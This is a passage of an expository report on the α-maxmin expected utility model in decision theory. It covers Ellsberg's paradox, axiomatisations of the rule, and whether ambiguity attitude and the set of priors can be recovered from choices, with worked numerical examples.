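# The α-maxmin expected utility model of ambiguity attitude

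## What is the α-maxmin rule, and which choices is it meant to explain?

The α-maxmin expected utility model (α-MEU) is a rule in decision theory for ranking options when the agent lacks the information to determine how likely their outcomes are. The agent considers a set of probability distributions, finds each option's lowest and highest expected utility across the set, and values the option at a weighted average of the two. The weight on the lowest, α, lies between 0 and 1 and is used to measure how strongly the agent avoids unknown probabilities. Economists adopted the rule because people's bets depart fairly regularly from the standard theory, which allows the agent only one distribution.

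### States, acts and expected utility

That standard theory is subjective expected utility (SEU). It describes a choice in terms of states, which are ways the world may turn out, and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates this with a cook who wonders whether to crack one more egg into an omelet. The two states are that the egg is fresh and that it is rotten. Cracking it yields a large omelet if it is fresh and a ruined omelet if it is rotten. Leaving it out yields a small omelet either way, so it is a constant act.

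Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. Suppose the cook gives the large omelet a utility of 1, the small one 0.7 and the ruined one 0, and thinks the egg is 90% likely to be fresh. The expected utility of cracking it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is more than the small omelet's 0.7, so the cook cracks the egg. In general, the expected utility of an act f under a probability distribution P is the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s)). The probabilities are "subjective" because they are the agent's own degrees of belief, which need not match any known frequency. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under exactly one such distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets out the theorem.

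The principle behind SEU that matters most here is independence. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts, f and g, and a coin is then tossed. On heads they get the act they chose, and on tails they get a third act, h. Independence requires an agent who prefers f to g to also prefer the mixture of f and h to the mixture of g and h, whether the coin is fair or biased. This seems reasonable, because the agent gets h on tails whichever act they choose.

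### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and the agent can bet $100 on its colour. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue. But most also prefer a bet that wins on blue or yellow to one that wins on red or yellow, so many people change their minds when yellow is added to both bets.

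No single probability for blue permits both choices. A person who maximises expected utility and wants the $100 picks whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring red to blue therefore requires P(red) > P(blue). Preferring blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires P(blue) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(blue) > P(red). If P(red) has its natural value of 1/3, P(blue) would have to be both below and above 1/3. How much the person values money doesn't affect this result, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

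Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the agent's information does not settle the probabilities. The chance of red is 30 in 90 and the chance of blue or yellow is 60 in 90, but the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 60 in 90. People usually choose the bet with the known chance both times. An agent's ambiguity attitude is how the agent responds to perceived ambiguity, whether by avoiding, seeking or ignoring it.

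The same pattern violates independence, and Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, use it to explain why someone might want to violate it. Suppose the bets on red and blue are each mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. A person who preferred red to blue may now prefer the blue–yellow mixture to the red–yellow one, because the bet on yellow hedges the bet on blue but not the bet on red. Every ball missing from blue is added to yellow, and vice versa, so the blue–yellow mixture wins with a chance of exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. They add that another person could have exactly the opposite preferences because they like speculating on the unknown proportion.

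### The two sources of the rule

If the trouble comes from requiring a single value for P(blue), an obvious remedy is to let the agent keep several. The survey *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) traces the α rule to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951 and Jean-Yves Jaffray in 1988. In its simplest form, Hurwicz's criterion uses no probabilities. The agent takes a weighted average of the utilities of an act's worst and best possible outcomes, and the weight on the worst expresses pessimism.

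Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the other ingredient in 1989. In their maxmin expected utility rule (MEU) the agent has a set of priors C, meaning a set of probability distributions over the states, and values an act by its lowest expected utility in that set:

MEU(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The α-MEU rule applies Hurwicz's weighting to Gilboa and Schmeidler's set:

α-MEU(f) = α · min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

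The more familiar rules are special cases of α-maxmin. If C contains a single distribution, the minimum and maximum expected utilities are equal, so α has no effect and the agent maximises SEU. With α = 1 the rule is MEU. With α = 0 it is maxmax, which values every act by its most favourable distribution. If C contains every possible distribution, the lowest expected utility of an act is the utility of its worst outcome and the highest is the utility of its best, so the rule becomes Hurwicz's criterion.

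In this report, α is the weight on the worst case, as in the work of Ghirardato and colleagues, who also gave axioms that imply the rule. Some authors put α on the best case instead, so an α of 0.3 in their notation is 0.7 here.

### The urn under the rule

A win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, so the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. The set C contains every distribution with P(red) = 1/3, P(blue) from 0 to 2/3, and P(yellow) = 2/3 − P(blue).

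| Bet wins on | Lowest chance | Highest chance | α-MEU value | Value at α = 1 | Value at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 | (1 − α) · 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1 − 2α/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The agent prefers red to blue when 1/3 > (1 − α) · 2/3, that is, when α > 1/2. The agent prefers blue-or-yellow to red-or-yellow when 2/3 > 1 − 2α/3, which also simplifies to α > 1/2. So the Ellsberg pattern appears exactly when α > 1/2, and the reverse pattern, in which the agent prefers the unknown chance both times, appears exactly when α < 1/2. At α = 1/2 the agent is indifferent in both choices, as is someone who believes P(blue) = 1/3.

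### Why a rule that allows both attitudes

MEU already explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn example, so the extra parameter needs some justification. One complaint is that MEU is too cautious. Hill considers an urn of black and white balls about which the agent knows nothing else. If C contains every possible composition, a bet on black is worth zero under MEU, so the agent would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones, which looks absurd. Under α-MEU, the bet on the unknown urn is worth 1 − α, so an agent with α = 0.6 values it at 0.4 and prefers it to the bet on the urn with one black ball.

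A defender of MEU can reply that C need not contain every probability the evidence allows. If P(black) is restricted to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, MEU also values the bet at 0.4. Hill asks why the set would then be narrower than the evidence allows. The agent may have further beliefs about the urn, or may simply mind uncertainty less, and MEU can represent either only through the set. α-MEU is attractive because it seems to represent the two separately, with perceived ambiguity in C and the agent's attitude to it in α. It is harder to establish whether a person's choices can distinguish them.

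The other complaint is that people do not always avoid ambiguity. Ellsberg suggested that they might prefer vague chances to clear ones when the probability of winning is small. Hill reports such a tendency: when the urns may contain ten colours instead of two, people lean towards the unknown urn. MEU cannot produce this preference if every composition is possible, because a bet on the unknown urn is then worth zero. α-MEU can, and with the same α that produces ordinary ambiguity aversion. A bet on one colour from the unknown urn is worth 1 − α in both cases, while the same bet on the known urn is worth 1/2 with two colours and 1/10 with ten. Anyone with α between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore prefers the known urn when there are two colours and the unknown urn when there are ten.

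When people bet on real events, their choices also depend on how much they think they know about the subject. Ghirardato and colleagues open their paper with an experiment in which Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 90 pedestrians on the Berkeley campus to price bets on the future temperature in San Francisco and in Istanbul. Each city had two complementary bets with a prize of $100, so one of the two was certain to win. On average, people would pay about $41 for the San Francisco pair and about $25 for the Istanbul pair.

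α-MEU has a ready account of the gap. Let w be the distance between the lowest and highest probability that the agent allows for the event. If utility is proportional to money, the values of the two complementary bets add up to $100 × [1 − (2α − 1)w]. For an agent with α above 1/2, a wider range for the unfamiliar city means a lower total. Both totals are so far below $100 that something besides ambiguity must have held the prices down, perhaps a general reluctance to gamble, and only the difference between the cities tells in favour of the model.

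Even that difference may depend partly on how the question was asked. Fox and Tversky argued that ambiguity aversion comes from comparison and disappears when people judge a vague bet without a clearer one beside it. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) supports a weaker version of this claim. In its experiments, the price gap between known and unknown bets shrank when people evaluated them separately, but it did not disappear. Both versions are hard for α-MEU to explain, because the rule values each act on its own and gives no reason for α or C to change when a second bet is presented.

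In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) looked for cases where people prefer the vaguer bet. In one experiment, students answered general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. When their confidence was 50% or less, paid participants bet on their own answer only 29% of the time. When it was 75% or more, paid participants did so 55% of the time and unpaid participants 69% of the time. Only the lottery had a clear probability, so people who were consistently ambiguity averse would have chosen it at every level of confidence.

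Another of their experiments tested the effect of knowledge separately from confidence. They recruited 23 students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the other way round, and had them predict football games and the state results of the 1988 presidential election. Each student then ranked sets of three bets with equal stated chances of winning: one on a prediction in the strong area, one on a prediction in the weak area, and one on a draw of numbered chips. The average rank, with 1 as the best, was 1.64 for the strong area, 2.12 for the chips and 2.23 for the weak area. Bets on the chips would have won 69% of the time and bets on the strong area only 60%, because the students were most overconfident about the subject they knew best.

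A pricing task gave a similar result without asking anyone for a probability. Students offered an average of $7.12 for bets with a $15 prize when the subject was familiar, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and $5.96 when it was unfamiliar, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. They offered $7 for a coin toss with the same prize.

Under Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis, people prefer, at a given judged probability, to bet where they feel knowledgeable. They suggest that this preference comes from how people assign credit and blame. Experts can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, whereas a novice's win is put down to luck and a novice's loss to ignorance.

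These results are a good reason to want a model that allows both attitudes, but they fit α-MEU less well than they first appear to. If a student's stated probability is the midpoint of the range the student considers possible, the student should prefer both vague bets to the chips when α is below 1/2, and the chips to both vague bets when α is above 1/2. The students' average ranks put the strong area first, the chips second and the weak area last, which requires a low α for the strong area and a high α for the weak one. More general rules, which Hill also mentions, let α vary with the act.

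Some of this behaviour may also have little to do with ambiguity. A bet on one's own judgement differs from a draw of chips not only in vagueness but also because the bettor's ability is at stake. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments to separate these factors and found strong evidence that ambiguity aversion and competence have separate effects. In the first, people chose a bet with clear odds over an ability-based bet when the ambiguity in the ability-based bet came from chance rather than from doubt about their own skill.

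## Which axioms yield the rule?

An observer can see which bets a person takes, but not the person's set of priors or value of α. Decision theorists therefore look for axioms, meaning conditions on a ranking of acts that hold exactly when a given formula reproduces the ranking. Savage found such axioms for SEU, and Gilboa and Schmeidler found them for MEU. Axioms for α-MEU have proved harder to find. Ghirardato and colleagues made the best-known attempt in a paper whose final version appeared in 2004. They first derive a set of priors from preferences, and then a weight.

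### Five axioms that leave attitude open

Write f ≽ g when the agent finds f at least as good as g. Write λf + (1 − λ)h for the mixture that, in every state, gives f's outcome with probability λ and h's outcome otherwise. Ghirardato and colleagues assume that:

1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. Certainty independence holds: f ≽ g exactly when λf + (1 − λ)x ≽ λg + (1 − λ)x, for every constant act x and every λ greater than 0 and at most 1.
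3. The ranking is continuous: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. The ranking is monotone: if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≽ g.
5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

A ranking with these properties is called an invariant biseparable preference. The properties are Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms without uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent who is indifferent between f and g to find a half-and-half mixture of them at least as good as either. Dropping that axiom allows the agent to prefer f or g to the mixture, and so to speculate rather than hedge.

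Certainty independence contributes most to the result. A constant act can't hedge anything, so someone who violates independence only to hedge or speculate has no reason to violate it when acts are mixed with a constant act. Together the axioms imply that a utility function u and a value function V represent the ranking. Adding a constant to the utility of f in every state adds the same constant to V(f), and multiplying all the utilities by a positive number multiplies V(f) by that number.

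### The preferences that survive every mixture

The agent unambiguously prefers f to g if λf + (1 − λ)h ≽ λg + (1 − λ)h for every act h and every λ above 0. In Ellsberg's urn, the usual preference for betting on red over blue fails this test, because mixing each bet with a bet on yellow can reverse it. A preference for a sure $100 over a bet on red is unambiguous.

Unambiguous preference typically leaves many pairs of acts unranked. It is the largest part of the agent's ranking that satisfies full independence. Ghirardato and colleagues credit the economist Klaus Nehring with first suggesting, in a 1996 talk, that this part could represent the ambiguity an agent perceives.

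Their theorem is that there is exactly one closed convex set of distributions C such that the agent unambiguously prefers f to g if and only if

E_P[u(f)] ≥ E_P[u(g)] for every P in C.

This is the revealed set of priors, also called the Bewley set after Truman Bewley, who had proved a similar result for a narrower class of state spaces. An agent who maximises SEU has a revealed set with one member. By definition, Ann perceives more ambiguity than Bob if all her unambiguous preferences are also his. This holds exactly when they have the same utility function, up to a choice of scale, and her set contains his.

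The set C describes the agent's behaviour and may not match the ambiguity the agent perceives. If someone knows that the odds are unclear but ignores this, and so never violates independence, C has only one member and is too small. C can also be too large, because people often violate independence even when they know all the probabilities, and the method attributes those violations to ambiguity too. Ghirardato and colleagues accept both errors because correcting them would require the observer to assume from the start that certain events are unambiguous.

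Under one further condition, the revealed set C also determines how beliefs should change with new information. The condition is that the agent's unambiguous preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning that if the agent unambiguously prefers one plan for the case that an event occurs, the agent still does after learning that the event has occurred. Ghirardato and colleagues show that this condition is equivalent to prior-by-prior updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in C.

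### From bounds to a weight

The next step is to show that V(f) lies between the lowest and highest expected utility of f over C. Take a constant act x whose utility equals the lowest of these. Every distribution in C rates f at least as highly as x, so the agent unambiguously prefers f to x, and therefore f ≽ x. The same argument works from above. When the two bounds differ, one can define a weight for each act:

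a(f) = (max − V(f)) / (max − min), so that V(f) = a(f) · min + (1 − a(f)) · max

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of E_P[u(f)] over C.

Any number between two others is a weighted average of them, so this formula has little content without a restriction on how a(f) can vary. The restriction is that two acts must have the same weight if they order the distributions in C in the same way, from worst to best. Suppose the revealed set for Ellsberg's urn fixes P(red) at 1/3 and lets only P(blue) vary. Acts that pay more on blue than on yellow then all order the distributions one way, and acts that pay more on yellow all order them the other way, so the agent has at most two weights for all acts on the urn. Acts that pay the same on blue and yellow have the same expected utility under every distribution in C, so they need no weight. Such acts are useless as hedges, and Ghirardato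 and colleagues call them crisp.

The weight measures ambiguity aversion. Ann is more ambiguity averse than Bob if, whenever she finds an act at least as good as some constant act, he does too. If both have the same utility function and revealed set, this holds exactly when her weight is at least as high as his for every act that isn't crisp. MEU is therefore the most ambiguity averse rule possible for a given C.

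The requirement of equal revealed sets is restrictive, since two people will often perceive different amounts of ambiguity. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, avoid it by representing the same class of rankings as a game between two players, Optimism and Pessimism. Optimism picks one set of distributions from a collection, and Pessimism then picks the worst distribution in that set. One agent is more ambiguity-averse than another when Pessimism has more power in this game.

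### The axiom that makes the weight constant

So far the weight may differ from act to act. Ghirardato and colleagues add a sixth axiom to obtain α-MEU. A certainty equivalent of f is a constant act that the agent finds exactly as good as f. Unambiguous preference is usually too incomplete to pick out just one, so it leaves a range of possible certainty equivalents, namely the constant acts whose utility lies between the lowest and highest expected utility of f over C. Under the sixth axiom, the agent is indifferent between any two acts with the same range.

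It is easy to see why V must then depend on the range, but less obvious why it must be a weighted average with a fixed α. The two properties of V supply the reason. Take any act whose range has some width. By adding a constant to its utilities and rescaling them, one can turn the range into the interval from 0 to 1. All acts with that range have the same value, by the new axiom, so call this value 1 − α. Undoing the rescaling gives

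V(f) = min + (1 − α)(max − min) = α · min + (1 − α) · max.

All six axioms therefore hold exactly when the agent follows α-MEU with the revealed set as the set of priors. If that set has more than one member, α is unique. This seems to give the model's users what they want, because they can derive both perceived ambiguity and the agent's attitude to it from a single preference ranking.

### Beliefs as derivatives

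Ghirardato and colleagues also characterise the revealed set C in a way that makes it much easier to calculate. Under SEU, raising an act's utility in state s by a small amount raises its value by P(s) times that amount, so the agent's probabilities are the derivatives of the value function. For other invariant biseparable preferences, the derivatives can differ from act to act, and at some acts they don't exist. C is then the value function's Clarke differential, a generalised derivative, at the point where utility is zero in every state. With finitely many states, C consists of the ordinary derivatives, wherever they exist, and all their averages and limits.

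Consider an agent with α = 3/4 who faces Ellsberg's urn and uses every distribution with P(red) = 1/3 and P(blue) from 0 to 2/3. Let r, b and y be the utilities that an act gives on red, blue and yellow. If b is greater than y, the worst case is P(blue) = 0 and the best is P(blue) = 2/3. The agent values the act as if P(blue) were 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, which gives

V = r/3 + b/6 + y/2.

If y is greater than b, the worst and best cases change places, and the agent acts as if P(blue) were 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. Then

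V = r/3 + b/2 + y/6.

The derivatives with respect to b are 1/6 and 1/2, so P(blue) runs from 1/6 to 1/2 in the revealed set, which is half as wide as the range the agent started with. The agent always uses whichever end of this narrower range is worse for the act, so the agent counts as pure maxmin under the theorem, with α = 1.

### Why finitely many states are a problem

The urn is an instance of a general result. In their comment *The a-MEU Model* (2009; journal version 2011), Eichberger, Grant and colleagues proved that with finitely many states, an α-MEU ranking satisfies these axioms only if α is 0 or 1, except in the trivial case of a single prior.

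The calculation for the urn suggests why. When 0 < α < 1, each derivative of the value function is an average αp + (1 − α)q, where p is a worst-case prior for some act and q is a best-case prior for the same act. If the revealed set were all of C, the extreme points of C (its corners, when C is a polygon) would have to be among these averages or their limits. But an extreme point can't be an average of two different members of the set, and p and q differ for every act with any spread. With finitely many states, every limit is also an average of two different priors, so the revealed set is always strictly smaller than C. If α is 0 or 1, each average is just q or just p, which can be an extreme point.

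The axioms hold in the Ellsberg urn, although they give a different α, but they can fail if the proportions of all three colours are unknown. Suppose the agent uses every possible distribution, again with α = 3/4. A bet on yellow and a bet on blue or yellow are then both worth 1/4, since each is certain to win under some distributions and certain to lose under others. The averages put 3/4 on one colour and 1/4 on another, so in the revealed set the chance of yellow runs from 0 to 3/4 and the chance of blue or yellow from 1/4 to 1. With these ranges, the agent's weight is 2/3 for the first bet and 1 for the second. The sixth axiom therefore fails, because the method gives a varying α even though the agent applied a constant one.

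With infinitely many states, intermediate values of α are possible, and Eichberger and colleagues give an example in which the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. To see how such cases arise, suppose that events are finite unions of intervals, each including its left end but not its right, and that the agent uses every distribution. If f is worse than g on some interval, mix each with an act h that gives a very bad outcome on half of that interval, a very good one on the other half, and a middling one everywhere else. If h has most of the weight, the worst and best outcomes of both mixtures lie inside the interval, where f is worse, so the mixture with f is worse too. The agent therefore unambiguously prefers f to g only if f is at least as good everywhere, which means that the revealed set contains every distribution and so matches the set the agent uses. The construction requires splitting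 the interval in two, which can't be done with a single state in a finite problem.

How serious this problem is depends on what C is meant to measure. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey had already objected in their 2006 comment, *Differentiating Ambiguity*, that for agents who follow Hurwicz's criterion, the revealed set depends on parameters that intuitively express attitude. This happens in the Ellsberg urn, where for any α above 1/2, P(blue) ranges from (1 − α) · 2/3 to α · 2/3 across the revealed set. Changing α alone therefore changes the ambiguity that the agent supposedly perceives. At α = 1/2, the range shrinks to the single value 1/3, and the agent seems to perceive no ambiguity.

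Ghirardato and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to identify what the agent has in mind. An observer who sees only choices can't tell the agent with α = 3/4 from a maxmin agent with the narrower range, because they rank every act identically. This is a fair defence of the revealed set as a summary of behaviour, but a weaker one of the sixth axiom as a foundation for α-MEU, since most applications and nearly all urn experiments have finitely many states and use the rule precisely because it allows values of α between 0 and 1.

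### Hartmann's axioms

The intermediate rule remains coherent despite this result because its formula still defines a complete ranking, but its axioms must allow C to differ from the revealed set. *Strength of preference over complementary pairs axiomatizes alpha-MEU preferences* (Hartmann, 2023) provides such axioms for every α except 1/2.

They rely on complementary acts. Two acts f and f′ are complementary if a half-and-half mixture of them is equally good in every state, so that each is a perfect hedge for the other. An example is a bet that gains one unit of utility if the ball is blue, together with a bet that loses one unit if it is blue. Hartmann (2021), in *α - Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, a draft of the same paper, compares two such pairs, (f, f′) and (g, g′), whose mixtures are equally good. Let x_f be a certainty equivalent of f. For α above 1/2, the two main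 axioms are:

- α-monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every state, then αx_f + (1 − α)x_f′ ≽ αx_g + (1 − α)x_g′.
- α-ambiguity attitude: if αx_f + (1 − α)x_f′ ≽ αx_g + (1 − α)x_g′, then the inequality still holds after one replaces f by any mixture of f and g, and f′ by the same mixture of f′ and g′.

For α below 1/2, the preferences between the weighted mixtures are reversed. Hartmann also keeps certainty independence, continuity, and a complete and transitive ranking, and requires every act to be at least as good as its worst outcome and no better than its best.

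The first axiom limits how unevenly the agent can respond to the two sides of a bet. If f is better than g in every state, then the complement g′ is better than f′ in every state. With α = 3/4, the gain in value from g to f must be between one third and three times the gain from f′ to g′. The second axiom allows the agent to dislike a hedge only if it likes the corresponding hedge between the complements enough to compensate. With α = 3/4, mixing the complements must add at least three times as much value as mixing the original acts takes away. At α = 1, given the other axioms, these two reduce to ordinary monotonicity and uncertainty aversion.

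These conditions look contrived until one sees what they are for. Hartmann pairs every α-MEU agent with a "pessimistic twin", who has the same utility function and the same priors but follows MEU. If the utilities of f and f′ add up to zero in every state, the twin's value for f is

MEU(f) = [αV(f) + (1 − α)V(f′)] / (2α − 1).

The formula works because the worst case for f is the best case for f′. Substituting the α-MEU formula for both values cancels the terms in the highest expected utility and leaves only the lowest. In the Ellsberg urn with α = 3/4, the bet that gains one unit on blue is worth 1/6, and its complement is worth −1/2. The twin's value is (3/4 × 1/6 − 1/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 0, which is the lowest chance of blue in the original range from 0 to 2/3.

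The proof then needs little new mathematics. Hartmann's two axioms hold exactly when the twin satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, so their 1989 theorem gives the set of priors. Hartmann avoids the finite-state problem because this set can be the wide one the agent started with.

One drawback is that α appears in the axioms themselves. An observer can use the theorem to test whether a ranking fits a particular value, such as α = 3/4, but each value requires a different test. As α falls from 1 towards 1/2, α-monotonicity becomes more demanding and α-ambiguity attitude less so, which means the tests are not ordered by strictness. One could instead require that the axioms hold for some unspecified α, but Hartmann finds this less compelling because the condition is hard to test and the representation is no longer unique. The same ranking can satisfy the axioms for several values of α,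 each with its own set of priors.

The other gap is α = 1/2, where the formula for the twin divides by zero. For an agent with this α, the values of complementary acts exactly offset each other whatever C is, so their sum contains no information about the priors. Hartmann shows that the natural versions of the two axioms are necessary in this case but not sufficient. With three states, an agent who values each act at its second-best outcome satisfies them, but no set of genuine probability distributions reproduces that ranking under α = 1/2. The draft leaves this case open.

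### Special sets and additional rankings

*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) reviews several earlier characterisations that obtained intermediate values of α by restricting the set of priors, C. Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant (2007) characterised agents who average an act's expected utility under one distribution with its worst and best outcomes. This is α-MEU where C is a shrunken copy of the set of all distributions. Gul and Pesendorfer (2015) let C contain every distribution that agrees with a benchmark on a chosen collection of events, much as the urn's set contains every distribution that gives red its known chance. Klibanoff, Mukerji, Seo and Stanca (2021) consider an endless series of similar trials and restrict C to distributions that treat the trials as independent and identically distributed. Each restriction suits some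 problems, but none covers an arbitrary set of priors.

More recent work tends to keep C general and assume more than one ranking. Frick and colleagues add a second, possibly incomplete ranking of the comparisons that the agent finds uncontroversial, and require C to represent that ranking instead of the unambiguous part of the agent's choices. In *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves*, Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues (2024) start from two selves with their own preferences, which the α-maxmin agent combines. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (2024) studies an incomplete ranking that places one act above another only if it does at least as well on both a worst-case and a best-case evaluation. These approaches avoid the finite-state problem by using information that a single ranking of acts does not contain, so anyone applying them must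 find a way to elicit it.

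## Can α and the set of priors be recovered from a person's choices?

Applied work such as *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) treats C as the ambiguity a person perceives and α as the person's attitude to it. Choices alone rarely support this interpretation, because different pairs of α and C often produce the same ranking of acts. In the previous section's Ellsberg urn example, an agent with α = 3/4 can rank every act exactly as a maxmin agent with a narrower set of priors does.

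### Many pairs, one ranking

Hartmann gives an example with three states and a central distribution P = (3/8, 1/4, 3/8). The set C is a ball around P: it contains every distribution that differs from P by at most r in the probability of any state. The least favourable member of C for an act f moves r of probability from f's best outcome to its worst, and the most favourable member does the reverse. The value of f is therefore

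V(f) = E_P[u(f)] − (2α − 1) · r · (best utility − worst utility).

The parameters α and r enter only through the product (2α − 1)r. Anyone who lowers α and widens the ball to compensate leaves the whole ranking unchanged, as in these three cases, where the product is always 1/16:

| α | Radius r | Range for the chance of state 2 | Value of a bet on state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 | 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 3/16 |
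| 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 to 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 3/16 to 5/16 | 3/16 |

The bet pays one unit of utility. The three agents assign the same value to it and to every other act, so an observer could describe the same person as mildly averse to a lot of ambiguity or as extremely averse to a little.

Frick and colleagues work out exactly when this happens, extending a 2006 result by Marciano Siniscalchi. They define the γ-expansion of a set C, for γ ≥ 1, as the set of all distributions γp + (1 − γ)q with p and q in C. Each of these lies on the line from q through p, at p or beyond it. Take two α-MEU agents with 1/2 < α₁ ≤ α₂, each with more than one prior. They have the same ranking exactly when their utility functions agree, up to a choice of scale, and C₁ is the γ-expansion of C₂ for

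γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2α₁ − 1).

When α₁ = 3/4 and α₂ = 1, γ is 3/2, which doubles the radius of a ball, as in the table. A symmetric result holds for values of α below 1/2.

A person's choices show whether α is above or below 1/2, and for any fixed α other than 1/2, at most one set of priors fits them. At α = 1/2, more than one set can fit the same choices. For example, an agent who looks like an ordinary expected utility maximiser may have a single prior, or may have α = 1/2 and any set that is symmetric around that prior.

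Hartmann proves that the values of α that fit a ranking always form a closed interval, because as α approaches 1/2, one of his two main axioms becomes stricter and the other becomes laxer. In the example, the interval runs from 5/8 to 1. A value below 5/8 would need a radius above 1/4, which would give state 2 a negative probability under some members of C. More generally, when α ≠ 1/2, the largest set that fits always contains a distribution that gives some possible event a probability of zero.

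Occasionally the interval contains only one value of α. Suppose there are three states, C contains every possible distribution, and α = 3/4. A lower α would require a larger set, and none exists. A higher α would require the agent's "pessimistic twin", which Hartmann's proof uses, to give positive weight to an act's best outcome simply because it is best, and with three states no maxmin agent does that. In the standard Ellsberg urn, only the split between blue and yellow is unknown, so C is a line segment. One can always shorten a segment and raise α, so α is not unique there.

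### When the agent learns something

If two descriptions of an agent imply the same choices, it may seem harmless to pick whichever is more convenient. Frick and colleagues show that it isn't harmless once the agent receives news. They compare two agents with three states:

- The first has α = 3/4 and every distribution on the segment from (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) to (1/6, 5/12, 5/12).
- The second has α = 1 and every distribution on the segment from (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

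The first set is the 3/2-expansion of the second, so the two agents rank all acts identically. For example, a bet that pays one unit on state 1 is worth 3/4 × 1/6 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 1/3 to the first agent. It is also worth 1/3 to the second agent, because 1/3 is the lowest probability of state 1 in the second set.

Both agents now learn that state 3 has not occurred, and they update prior by prior. The first agent's range for state 1 becomes 2/7 to 10/11, so the bet is worth 3/4 × 2/7 + 1/4 × 10/11 = 34/77, or about 0.44. The second agent's range becomes 1/2 to 4/5, so the bet is worth 1/2. If offered a sure 0.47 instead of the bet, the first agent accepts and the second declines.

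This happens because Bayes' rule involves division, so expanding a set and then updating it gives a different result from updating it and then expanding it. Expanding the second agent's updated set would give a range from 7/20 to 19/20, and an agent with α = 3/4 and that range would still agree with the second agent, but the first agent's range is different.

Axioms about a single ranking of acts therefore can't justify prior-by-prior updating for α-MEU, because the ranking doesn't determine which set of priors to update. Ghirardato and colleagues' revealed set is unique, so one could always update that. In this example, though, it is the second agent's set, so using it means treating the first agent as a maxmin agent.

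### Asking which comparisons are uncontroversial

Frick and colleagues respond by observing a second ranking in addition to the complete ranking, which describes the agent's forced choices. In this second ranking, mentioned earlier, f is uncontroversially at least as good as g exactly when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in C.

One axiom, security-potential dominance, connects the two rankings. An act f is at least as secure as g if f uncontroversially matches or beats every constant act that g does. It has at least as much potential as g if every constant act that uncontroversially matches or beats f also uncontroversially matches or beats g. The axiom requires that if f meets both conditions, the agent finds f at least as good as g when forced to choose.

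One act offers more security than another if its lowest expected utility over C is at least as high, and more potential if its highest expected utility over C is at least as high. The axiom therefore makes forced choices depend only on these two numbers. If the complete ranking is also invariant biseparable, it must weight them by a fixed α, for much the same reason as in the derivation from Ghirardato and colleagues' sixth axiom.

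Both parameters are then unique, provided C has more than one member. Take the agent in the table with α = 3/4. This agent finds the bet on state 2 uncontroversially at least as good as any sure utility up to 1/8, and uncontroversially no better than any sure utility from 3/8 upwards. In between, the agent has no settled view, but when forced to choose is indifferent between the bet and a sure 3/16. Hence

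α = (3/8 − 3/16) / (3/8 − 1/8) = 3/4.

The agents with α = 5/8 and α = 1 would give the same answer when forced to choose, but their uncontroversial comparisons would differ. An observer can find α from uncontroversial comparisons among bets with two outcomes, without knowing the whole second ranking. If α isn't 1/2, the forced choices then determine C.

With C known, one can compare the attitudes of people who perceive different amounts of ambiguity, which the revealed set did not allow. Suppose Ann's range for one act equals Bob's range for another. If Ann accepts a sure amount in place of her act whenever Bob accepts it in place of his, her α is at least as high as Bob's. Prior-by-prior updating also becomes well defined, although the axiom Frick and colleagues use for it fixes only the new set. The agent's α may change with the news, as they suggest it might after a surprising event.

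The second ranking is hard to collect in practice. Frick and colleagues point to an experimental method from 2006, in which people can pay a small amount to keep the option of revising a choice later. Someone who pays presumably hasn't settled which option is better. But the method can err, because a person might also pay out of general caution, or decline because the fee isn't worth it.

### Ellsberg bets with a movable probability

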